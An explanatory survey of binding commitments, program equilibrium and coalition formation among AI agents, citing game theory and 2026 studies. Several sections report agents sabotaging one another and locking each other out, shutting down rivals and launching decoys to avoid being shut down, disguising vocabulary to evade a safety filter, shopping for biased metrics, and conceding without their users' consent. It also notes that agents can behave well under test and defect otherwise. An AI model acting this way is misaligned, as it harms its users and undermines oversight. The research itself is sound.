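AI companies often publish model cards, which describe a model's purpose, evaluation and limits. Tewolde proposes similar *mechanism cards* for arrangements between agents. Each card would list the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its theoretical guarantees, the version researchers tested, how well that version performed, and any safety failures they observed.

A card for CoopEval's contracts, for example, would list a platform that sees every action and can move points between agents. It would give the theorem as the guarantee and 0.80 as the average score across six models and four games. Under failures, it could include that one model earned less in the public goods game than it would have if everyone had defected. The entry on what happens when an agent refuses to hand over points it owes would be blank.

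Such a card would help an operator rule out mechanisms it cannot support. The owner of a single server can run a mediator for every agent on it. But two companies in countries whose courts do not recognise each other's judgments may have to rely on repetition alone, even if contracts score well. Tewolde expects that no mechanism will be best everywhere, and wants evaluations to record who benefits from the cooperation and who bears its burdens.

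## Binding commitments between AI systems

Agents in CoopEval could not break a contract they had signed. Outside a laboratory, agents can often break their agreements, and the firms that run them can overrule them. What the agents can achieve together then depends on whether they can make binding commitments.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, A does better by defecting, even if it has promised to cooperate and can predict with certainty that B will cooperate. A commitment makes it impossible for a party to break its promise, or makes the party lose more than it gains by breaking it. A commitment device is anything that binds a party in this way, such as a deposit of 2 points that A loses if it defects. A commitment is credible if the other party has good reason to believe that it will hold.

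The terms of a commitment matter too. If A binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, B defects and gets 3. If A binds itself to copy B's choice, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives legal contracts as an example of such conditional commitments, because each side agrees to honour the contract only if the other does. Price-matching is another example, but it can hurt customers. If every shop in a town promises to match its competitors' prices, no shop gains by cutting its own, so they can all charge what a monopolist would.

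### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic tested what agents do when they have conflicting orders and no commitment device. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's accounts, and disguised their own software so the others would leave it alone. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some when all three accepted a truce, while the rest never settled.

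With Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to step in. But Mythos agents often locked the others out before reversing this and making peace.

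The 98% figure is limited evidence that capable agents can do without commitment devices, because it came from three copies of one model, working for what looked like one organisation, with no money at stake. The copies could also leave the decision to a human, whereas agents of rival firms may have no human judge they would all accept.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents devised their own way to settle the matter by holding a tournament, which the best-performing version of the program would win. A tournament avoids the losses from fighting. For example, suppose control of the program is worth 9 points, three agents are equally likely to win a fight, and each loses 2 points by fighting. Each agent then gains an average of 3 − 2 = 1 point from a fight, compared with 3 points from a fair tournament.

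Agents in a tournament still need to commit to accepting the result, because a loser has 0 points and could expect 1 from restarting the fight. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agents working in Go and TypeScript lost to the one working in Rust and handed over the program, though Anthropic describes nothing that would have forced them to.

The contest may not have been fair, either. The Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". In the example with 9 points, if Rust wins the tournament 70% of the time, each of the other agents can expect 1.35 points. That is still more than they can expect from a fight, so all the agents can agree even to a skewed contest.

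A more serious objection is that the losing agents had no right to concede. Each was following a user's order, and the users had not agreed to the contest or to how it was judged. In the agents' defence, a user gains little from a fight that leaves the program unusable. But the agents could have stopped fighting and asked their users before conceding. Without the users' consent, the settlement also may not last, because a dissatisfied user can start a new agent with the same order.

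Agents have also fought after being put together by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes agents solving mathematics problems. A fault sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an online service. Many of the agents shut down others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by launching decoys. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reacting to keywords in their reasoning and began disguising their vocabulary.

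Anthropic found only one such incident when it monitored its internal use of the model, so there is no reason to think these incidents are common. The incident is still striking because the agents' tasks did not conflict. Separate folders and a quota for each agent would probably have helped, but a commitment device would not have, because the agents had misunderstood what was stopping their work.

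### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents keep promises and how much they gain when they can make those promises binding. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a 16-square board between opposite corners. Each step costs a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, plus two green chips each, so they often need each other's colours. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes six chips, so the highest possible combined score is 140 points.

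Players could promise to pay for a partner's later steps. They failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, either because they refused to pay or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Under one type of contract, the players agreed before the first move which squares each would pay for. Another model turned the deal into structured data, and the game made the payments automatically. A player that could not pay what it owed dropped to zero points. With these coded contracts, the average total rose from about 108 points (77% of the maximum) to about 125 (89%).

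A binding contract can also do harm if its terms are vague. In another version, the players' conversation served as the contract, and a judge model decided at each turn whether the deal covered the move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and 46% with a conversational one.

Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed help with two, so most pairs still had to trade during the game. Players with conversational contracts proposed only half as many of these trades, and when they rejected one, they nearly always said the contract made it unnecessary. They overestimated what their contracts covered and would have done better without them.

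On half of the boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue could not. On these boards, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no clear difference to Red's. Red scores 70 points if it finishes alone by the shortest route and loses 5 for every chip it gives away, so it gains from helping only if Blue gives it more in return than it loses. Red seldom got such a deal when the players negotiated over squares. When they negotiated over points instead, the deals were much less equal. On 39% of these boards, only one player was due any points from the other, and when Red made take-it-or-leave-it offers, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

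Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board, and stronger models have since replaced all six. Still, their results fill part of the gap that CoopEval left in premise 4. Several of these agents often broke their word when they were free to do so.

### Programs that read each other

The game enforced every contract in CT-Bench. Firms with no common enforcer might be able to use their agents' own code to make commitments binding. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*.

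Each party submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs either "cooperate" or "defect". The programs are in equilibrium if neither party would gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. When A and B both submit this program, they get 2 points each. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the parties meet only once and no outsider enforces it.

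But this kind of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to make the copies defect against each other. To cooperate this way, two rival firms would have to run identical code and install every update at the same moment.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) proposes programs that cooperate if they find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with them, and otherwise defect. The other program does not have to match them exactly. No opponent can exploit them, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

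Two such programs cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. A cooperates only if it can prove that B will, and B cooperates only if it can prove that A will, so one might expect neither to find a proof.

1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program would find the proof, and so both would cooperate.
3. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself. It can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
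4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. The system can therefore prove that both programs cooperate. Both find the proof and cooperate.

This works only if the programs search through long enough proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of the argument for one proof system. The programs don't have to be exact copies to cooperate, and can be written quite differently. But useful proofs about what a large neural network will do may be impossible to find.

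Another solution is for each program to simulate the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, A may simulate B, which simulates A, and so on. Each step has a probability ε of ending the chain in cooperation, which every earlier program then copies. If ε is 5%, the chain has 20 steps on average.

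Cooperating with this program also earns more points than defecting. A program that always defects gets 3 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, or 1.1 on average, while one that always cooperates gets 2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. His *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) adds that programs based on simulation can cooperate with programs based on proofs, so two firms would not have to choose the same method.

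Simulation is harder with three or more parties. If each program simulates two others 95% of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call this a "hydra". The five agents on the 20-teraflop server therefore could not use the two-party program unchanged.

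### Code that firms show and code that they run

All of these programs depend on each party seeing the code the other will actually run. Suppose B's firm can replace a cooperative program with one that defects but looks the same to A. A's program cooperates either way, so B gets 3 by switching. A's firm can reason the same way. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both parties can make any change without detection, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the programs could not read each other, which means that both defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

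Testing an agent gives less protection than reading its code. If one party can only check how another's agent behaves in a set of test situations, that agent can behave well in those and defect in all others. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to AI models that can tell when someone is testing them. Rival firms would therefore need proof that the agent they inspected is the one running, and they are unlikely to want to show each other how their best models work. They could avoid the problem by replacing their agents with a single system that pursues an agreed mix of their goals, but they would then have to share control of it.

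Even with full access to the code, someone has to understand it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models to interpret code approximately where formal proofs are impractical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code.

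Those scores may be good enough to support cooperation. Suppose A cooperates whenever it judges B's program to be cooperative, and its judgment is right with probability a whether B cooperates or defects. B then gets 2a points on average by cooperating and 3 − 2a by defecting, so B scores higher by cooperating if a is above 75%. At 88%, B averages 1.76 points by cooperating and 1.24 by defecting. But the people who wrote the 239 programs were not trying to mislead a reader. A firm that wanted to exploit A would write code that looked cooperative, and A's accuracy could then be much lower.

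Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs for ten rounds of play, each time with access to the opponent's previous program. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each round consisted of ten moves, the agents turned to simple variants of tit-for-tat. Because they could cooperate through repetition, the experiment provides little evidence about whether reading each other's code would sustain cooperation between agents that meet only once.

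### Agents that expect to think alike

Agents built on the same model might cooperate for a different reason. If two such agents, A and B, tend to make the same decisions, A may conclude that B will probably cooperate if A does.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn this idea into a formal definition of equilibrium. Suppose both agents are about to defect, and A believes that if it switches, B will switch too with probability b. By switching to cooperation, A expects 2b points instead of 1. If both are about to cooperate, A expects 3 − 2b points instead of 2 by switching to defection. When b is above one half, A expects to gain by switching to cooperation and lose by switching to defection, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind. At b = 0, the definition is the same as Nash's.

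Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. According to causal decision theory, A should consider only what its choice will cause. A's choice does not cause B's, so A should defect even against an exact copy of itself. Under evidential decision theory, A can treat its choice as evidence of what B will do. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the dispute to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already acted on a prediction of your choice. In tests with such puzzles, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sided with causal decision theory less often than earlier models, continuing a recent trend.

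Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and had them play the prisoner's dilemma once. Without a score, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated at 100%.

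Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when the prompt said the scores came from random die rolls or coin tosses, which makes the results less encouraging. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded these meaningless scores, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A dishonest agent could therefore gain these models' cooperation just by showing them a high score.

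The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. With scores based on moral questions, agents averaged 1.73 points each, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. With scores based on a very hard exam, where the models' answers differed more, they averaged only 1.02. But when the models read each other's exam answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, the average rose to 1.62. The models seem to have mistaken a familiar style of reasoning for a tendency to make the same choices.

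A similarity score only predicts what agents will do, so it does not stop them from defecting. Agents that think alike can also all choose the wrong action. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time.

### Extortion and races to commit first

Binding commitments can make cooperation safe, but they can also make threats credible. Suppose A and B share a network link, and each would lose 5 points if A jammed it. B can ignore a non-binding threat to jam the link, because A would hurt itself by carrying it out. But if A can bind itself to jam the link unless B gives it 4 points, B loses less by giving in, so the commitment lets A extort B.

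Program equilibrium does not prevent unequal deals. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes, as long as each party gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which is 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma. A could submit a program that defects 40% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and all of the time otherwise. If B always cooperates, A gets 2.4 points and B gets 1.2. B would still choose to cooperate, because it would get at most 1 point by doing anything else.

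B could protect itself by committing never to give in. If A learns of this before committing to the threat, it has no reason to make it. But if A has already bound itself, the link goes down and both lose 5 points. Each side therefore has an incentive to commit first.

Agents that gain by committing first may rush to make incompatible commitments, which Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called the *commitment races problem* in 2019. Suppose two agents share 10 units of compute, and each asks for either 4 or 6. Each gets what it asked for if the requests total at most 10, and otherwise both get nothing. An agent that visibly commits to 6 before the other has decided will get 6, because the other's best option is then to ask for 4. If both commit to 6 before seeing the other's commitment, both get nothing.

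Let q be the chance of such a clash when both agents rush, and suppose that otherwise each is equally likely to be first. Rushing is then worth 5(1 − q) on average, compared with 4 for letting the other agent go first, so both have a reason to rush whenever q is below 20%. An agent may even do better by not finding out what the other is doing, since it cannot give in to a threat it has not heard. Software can make and announce commitments in milliseconds, so both agents could be committed before any person has looked at the terms.

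A platform can limit the danger by enforcing only commitments that every affected party has signed. B would not sign A's threat to jam the link. Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts require similar consent, and the rule would also exclude the one-sided payment that worked as a threat in Geffner and colleagues' game of chicken. But the rule cannot stop a firm from building a threat into its own agent's code and showing the code to its rivals.

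### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed another response in 2021, which accepts that agents may clash and tries to make the clashes less harmful. They consider owners who delegate a decision to agents without knowing how the agents will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every owner at least as well off, however the agents would have played the original game. The owners can therefore agree to it without estimating how likely a clash is.

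If neither of the two agents that share 10 units of compute can commit first, there is an equilibrium in which each asks for 6 with probability 1/3. They clash by both asking for 6 one time in nine, which leaves them with nothing, and each gets 4 units on average. If their owners arrange for a clash to leave each agent with 3 units instead, and the agents go on asking for 6 just as often, each owner's average rises from 4 to about 4.33.

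However, agents have less reason to avoid a clash when it is less harmful. In the corresponding equilibrium of the new game, each asks for 6 with probability 2/3, so they clash four times in nine. The average payoff is back to 4, and the whole gain is lost. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose instructing the agents to treat the milder clash as if it were as bad as the original one. The agents then bargain as before, but their owners suffer less when bargaining fails.

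A safe Pareto improvement works only if each owner can check the other's instructions. If B's agent asks for 6 only a third of the time, A's owner could secretly tell its agent to ask for 6 every time and get 5 units on average instead of 4.33. If both owners do this, their agents clash every time and get 3 each, less than they had without the arrangement. The arrangement therefore needs its own credible commitment that neither owner will secretly change its agent's instructions.

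A milder clash may also encourage owners to race. If both rush to commit and a clash yields 3 units, rushing is worth 5 − 2q on average, where q is the chance of a clash. This exceeds 4 whenever q is below 50%, compared with 20% when a clash left them with nothing. The agents' instructions do not prevent this if the owners decide when to commit.

The method also does not make outcomes fairer. It leaves each successful bargain as it was, so an agent that would have pushed its rival down to 4 units still does so. By contrast, the tournaments between the Mythos 5 agents could change who won. An agent strong enough to lock the others out might have lost a tournament judged on performance, so the tournament was not a safe Pareto improvement for that agent's user, even if it spared everyone the damage of a fight.

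## Which coalitions hold together

Two parties can only make a deal with each other or go without one. With three or more, some can form a coalition, share what it gains, and leave the rest out. Members join because they expect to do better inside the coalition than outside, and they may leave if they stop expecting that.

Unlike a coalition of competing systems, a team built by one owner lasts as long as the owner wants it to. If a firm sets up five agents to write a program, the firm decides which agents belong and keeps what they produce, and no agent can take its work to a rival.

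Agents can also act alike without forming a coalition. The Gemini agents that crowded onto the same side in Chong and colleagues' game had no agreement and nothing to share, and in Johnson's experiment, outside code sorted the agents into factions. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found factions that nobody had set up. The researchers asked groups of 9 to 25 agents, built on three to five model families, to elect a leader by a three-quarters vote or agree on which members to remove. The whole group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by siding with its own family.

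When the agents could see one another's model family, they split along family lines. They also split when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours. These factions had nothing to divide among their members, so they weren't coalitions, but they still made the group worse at its task. On average, visible labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81% and raised token use by 55%. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while the operator keeps a record of them. The operator could then still set one quota per owner.

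### The core

Game theorists work out whether a coalition will last by starting with a *value function*, v, which gives the amount each possible group could earn on its own. Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, belong to different firms. Each earns 1 alone, any two earn 3 together, and all three earn 6 together, so v(A) = 1, v(AB) = 3 and v(ABC) = 6.

The *core* is the set of ways to divide the joint value so that no subgroup could earn more by leaving than its members now receive. An equal split gives each system 2. A system that left alone would get 1, and a pair that left would get 3 instead of 4, so the equal split is in the core. Some unequal splits are too, such as 3, 2 and 1. No split in the core gives a system more than 3, because the other two would then receive less than the 3 they could earn by leaving together.

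Sometimes the core is empty, which means that for every possible division, some subgroup could do better by agreeing on a different one. Suppose three firms vote each month on how to divide a fixed supply of compute, and any two can outvote the third. If A and B agree to take half each, C can offer B 60% and keep 40%. That would leave A with nothing, so A would gain by offering C half, and the bargaining starts again. Whatever the division, some pair has less than the whole supply and could vote to take all of it. Firms that want a lasting division should fix their quotas in a contract instead of voting on them every month.

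### What scarcity does to a coalition

Suppose a shortage cuts the joint value of the three systems from 6 to 4, while pairs still earn 3 and single systems still earn 1. If a, b and c are the systems' shares, a core division needs

a + b ≥ 3, a + c ≥ 3 and b + c ≥ 3.

Adding these inequalities counts each share twice, so 2(a + b + c) ≥ 9 and the shares must total at least 4.5. Only 4 is available, so the core is empty. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently proved that a general version of this test, with suitable weights on the subgroups, detects every empty core.

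If the systems split the 4 equally, each gets about 1.33. A and B can leave and get 1.5 each, which leaves C with 1. C can then offer A 1.6 to switch partners and keep 1.4. B is now left with 1, and it can win C over by offering 1.6. Some pair can always gain by breaking the current agreement.

This result depends on pairs keeping their value when the whole group loses some. That could happen if a project for three systems needs 30 megawatts, a project for two needs 20, and the local grid can now supply only 22. If the shortage instead raises electricity prices, pairs probably lose value too, and the coalition may survive. When the group's joint value falls from 6 to 4, the core is empty only if pairs earn more than about 2.67 each, so a loss of a third of a point per pair is enough to save the coalition.

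Scarcity can strengthen a coalition. If three systems can get chips only by buying together, single systems and pairs earn nothing, so every division of the joint value is in the core. This may be one reason bitter rivals have formed alliances to get computing power.

Members of a coalition with an empty core can still bind themselves to stay. Starting from an equal split of 4, two systems that leave together gain about 0.17 each, so an exit fee slightly above that amount for each system would remove the incentive to leave. A subsidy of 0.5 would also work, because it would raise the joint value to 4.5. The fee requires someone who can collect it from a member that has already left.

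### The Shapley value

A division in the core can be very unequal. Suppose firm A owns a data centre with room for one large model, and firms B and C each have a model but no chips. A can earn 6 with either of them. All three together still earn 6, because there is no room for a second model, and no group without A earns anything. The only division in the core gives A everything. If B received 1, for example, A and C would share 5, but they could earn 6 without B.

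In 1953, Shapley proposed another way to divide the joint value. Suppose the parties join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the value it adds when it joins. A party's *Shapley value* is the average amount it receives over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
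| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4** | **1** | **1** |

B and C each get 1 because A would need each of them if the other were absent. Many people would find this division fairer than giving everything to A, but it isn't in the core, since A and B together receive 5 and could earn 6 without C. When data centres are scarce, their owners have little reason to accept this division unless something binds them to it.

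The Shapley value is more practical when nobody can leave. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) notes that researchers already use it to divide credit within teams of AI agents, but that they treat each team's membership as fixed.

### Outsiders can change what a coalition is worth

A value function gives each group a single number, which makes sense only if the group's earnings don't depend on what everyone else does. On the 20-teraflop server, a group's earnings depend on what the other agents request. Suppose all five agents form a coalition and request 4 teraflops each, and then one leaves and requests 8. If the other four stay together, they do best by requesting 3 each, which brings the total to exactly 20, and the agent that left gets its full 8. If they break up and everyone requests 8, the agent that left gets only 2.

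An agent that expects the others to stay together therefore gains by leaving. The others could threaten to break up, but breaking up would cut their own shares from 3 to 2, so the agent may not believe them. Delegating to a mediator, as described earlier, would make the threat credible.

### Agents that choose their own group

Agents often can't pay one another, so each agent's main decision is which group to join. In a *hedonic game*, every agent ranks the groups it could belong to based only on who else is in them. A grouping is *Nash-stable* if no single agent would rather move to another group or be alone.

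Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable grouping. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25. Together they earn 0.63 and split it equally, about 0.32 each. The weak agent therefore wants to join the strong one, but once it does, the strong agent wants to leave. This happens because Nash stability assumes that an agent can join a group without permission. If groups can refuse newcomers, the strong agent turns the weak one away and both stay alone.

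Guo and colleagues also tested whether language-model agents settle into Nash-stable groups. Six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, sorted themselves into groups to answer questions that required mathematics, facts and logic. One agent could move per round, and an episode ended when no agent chose to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods.

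When agents simply stated which group they preferred, 42% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable grouping. This rose to 58% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and to 73% when a prompt told agents to compare the members' skills, estimate how well each group would do, and weigh the burden of coordination. Agents given this prompt also gave the same answer 86% of the time when asked to repeat a comparison, compared with 64% for agents that simply stated a preference. The share of episodes ending in a stable grouping fell from 82% with four agents to 57% with ten.

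These percentages measure how often agents said they were content with their group, not whether they were right to be. Under the study's formula for a group's value, each of the six agents would do best alone. The stronger GPT-4 agent, for example, would get 0.57 alone and less than 0.2 in any pair, yet the average group had 2.1 members. The formula may penalize coordination too heavily, but if so, we can't tell from the study what the agents gained by staying together. The models also all date from 2024.

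Nash stability is also a weak test because it ignores joint departures. If every group splits its earnings equally in the earlier shortage example, each of the three systems gets 1.33 in the full coalition and would get 1 alone, so the full coalition is Nash-stable. But it isn't in the core, since A and B could leave together and get 1.5 each. Firms can easily arrange a joint exit, so a coalition of firms needs protection against group departures too.

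However, a grouping can pass the core test and still fail the test for Nash stability. Once A and B have left, no group can form in which every member does better than before, so the new grouping passes the hedonic version of the core test. It is not Nash stable, because C would rather join A and B and get 1.33. C's preference matters only if A and B cannot keep it out.

Both tests assume that agents leave when they would do better elsewhere. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The study put agents into groups with arbitrary names, had them divide points for ten rounds, and then tested whom they favoured. When giving points away left the agents worse off, a group's name alone had a small effect, typically about 2 points out of 10. Seeing how their group behaved had a larger effect, adding about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.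 When agents read an invented history in which their own group favoured the other side, they favoured the other side too.

Members of these groups did not leave for a richer group on their own, even when moving was free. But many agents on weaker models moved when the richer group invited them. A coalition of such agents could last longer than its payoffs seem to justify, then break up when a rival starts recruiting. This may matter less with newer models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost always split the points evenly, although Astra took sides after reading an invented history of favouritism.

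### Finding partners across a network

The agents in these examples already know their possible partners, but agents on a large network first have to find them. *Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proposes an algorithm for finding partners without a central coordinator. Each node in the network is an institution or computer that runs its own agents.

1. A node has a task it can't complete alone and lists the skills the task requires.
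2. It looks among its direct neighbours for groups that, together with itself, have all those skills.
3. For each group, it checks whether the reward for the task would cover every member's costs.
4. It picks the group that needs the least total effort.
5. If no group qualifies, it extends the search by one more link and tries again, up to a set limit.

Yang and Zhu tested the algorithm on a simulated network of 40 nodes, with a medical task that required five skills, from reading intake forms to checking insurance cover. The algorithm found a coalition of three nodes within two links of the start. Their costs totaled 4.51 and the reward was 8.25, leaving a surplus of 3.74.

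The algorithm checks only that no member loses by taking part. It sets the value of every node's alternatives to zero because it assumes there is only one task at a time, and Yang and Zhu leave simultaneous tasks to future work. Under resource pressure, however, rival tasks are normal. If the three nodes split the surplus equally, each gets about 1.25, so a node that could earn 2 on a rival task would leave.

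The search also takes much more computation in a crowded neighbourhood, since 20 nearby nodes can form more than a million groups. The node that starts the search needs information about how many resources the others need for their work. A node that overstates its needs may get a larger share of the reward, as long as the coalition still chooses it.

### Alliances that nothing enforces

Many alliances have no contract, and members can betray one another. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) studies such alliances in a board game based on *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. They can negotiate in private, promise not to attack, and send one another troops, but the game doesn't enforce promises.

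The first player to reach its goal wins alone, so allies cannot share a victory. In one game, Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted more of its help, and then turned against Blue to win on turn 17.

These short-lived alliances still helped agents win. Agents that could not negotiate won 12.3% of their games, compared with 22.2% for the same mix of models under normal rules. Loyalty did not seem to help. When the researchers told agents to stick to one partner, the agents kept more of their promises (77% instead of 71%) but won only 16.7% of games, a drop that could be due to chance. When told to deceive others where necessary, they kept 62% of their promises and won 32.7% of games.

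Forty people also played 82 games in total, each against three AI opponents. They won 41.5% of them, about as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro did from the same starting positions (44.6%) and far more than the mix of six models (22.0%). People bargained harder, making an average of 0.06 promises of troops per deal, compared with 0.38 for the mixed models, and they were less likely to accept an offer without a counteroffer. Telling the models to push for better terms raised their win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, so an agent that agrees too easily may represent its owner poorly, even if it is a pleasant ally.

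It is less clear whether models are more reliable allies than people. People kept 65% of their promises and the mixed models kept 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 78%, clearly more than people. In the abstract of the conference version of *Cooperate to Compete*, the claim that people are less reliable covers only the best human players and the best model. Although Gemini kept more of its promises than the mixed models, it deceived the other side more often, in 31% of its negotiations compared with 20%.

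The game had a single winner and a definite end, both of which encourage betrayal. Firms that can share profits and expect to deal with each other for years have more reason to stay loyal. But firms competing for one contract, or for the last available block of chips, are in much the same position as the players.

### Rivalry between blocs

A coalition that holds together may still make the wider system less stable. Suppose four systems, A, B, C and D, compete for the same resource. A can ally with B, and C with D. The first number in each cell is what A and B each get, and the second is what C and D each get.

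| | C and D separate | C and D allied |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B separate** | 1, 1 | 0.25, 1.5 |
| **A and B allied** | 1.5, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Each pair does better by forming an alliance, whatever the other pair does, but when both do, every system gets 0.75 instead of 1. If a system that left its ally would get 0.25, no system would leave, even though all four would gain if both alliances dissolved. This is a prisoner's dilemma between blocs, and the stability of each alliance helps it persist.

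The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that agents face pressure to join a bloc. In *Cooperate to Compete*, agents won about half as often when they couldn't negotiate. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulated run with scarce resources in which a selfish agent repeatedly attacked another selfish agent that it regarded as its most dangerous competitor. A coalition of cooperative agents later eliminated the attacker, which by then had no allies.

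Hostility between blocs can also be stable. According to the sociological theory of structural balance, relations among three parties are balanced if all three are friends, or if two are friends and both are hostile to the third. When every set of three is balanced, the population forms either one friendly group or two hostile factions, and both outcomes count equally as balanced. *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (2024) reports that groups of three language-model agents can reach this kind of balance.

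Larger blocs might nevertheless reduce conflict, because they leave fewer independent parties to start it. In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents decided in each period whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. Attacks ended 65% of games between two agents and 81% of games among three. If two of three rivals merged, the risk of an attack might therefore fall.

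However, most of this difference may reflect the extra agent. If attacks occur in 65% of games between two agents that decide independently, they would occur in 79% of games among three such agents. The agents also had no way to form alliances, so the experiment can't show how a merged pair would treat its remaining rival. Communication made a larger difference than the number of agents. When two agents could send each other public messages, attacks ended only 42.5% of games, even though the messages were not binding. Rival blocs could set up such a channel without either bloc dissolving.

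## Coalitions that harm outsiders

Suppose two sellers run their agents on the same server, which loses jobs whenever both use it at once. The sellers could agree to take turns using it, or to sell less so that prices rise. Under either agreement, each seller passes up chances to gain on its own, and both end up better off. Collusion is cooperation that benefits its members at the expense of outsiders. Agreeing to sell less is collusion because customers pay more for fewer goods, but taking turns on the server normally isn't, because it doesn't harm customers.

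Suppose two sellers make the same product, its price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the sellers compete, each makes 30 units, the price is 40, and each earns 30 × (40 − 10) = 900. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium. If the sellers instead form a cartel and act as a single monopolist, they make 45 units in total, the price rises to 55, and each earns 22.5 × (55 − 10) = 1,012.50.

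| | B makes 22.5 | B makes 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes 22.5** | 1,012.50, 1,012.50 | 843.75, 1,125 |
| **A makes 30** | 1,125, 843.75 | 900, 900 |

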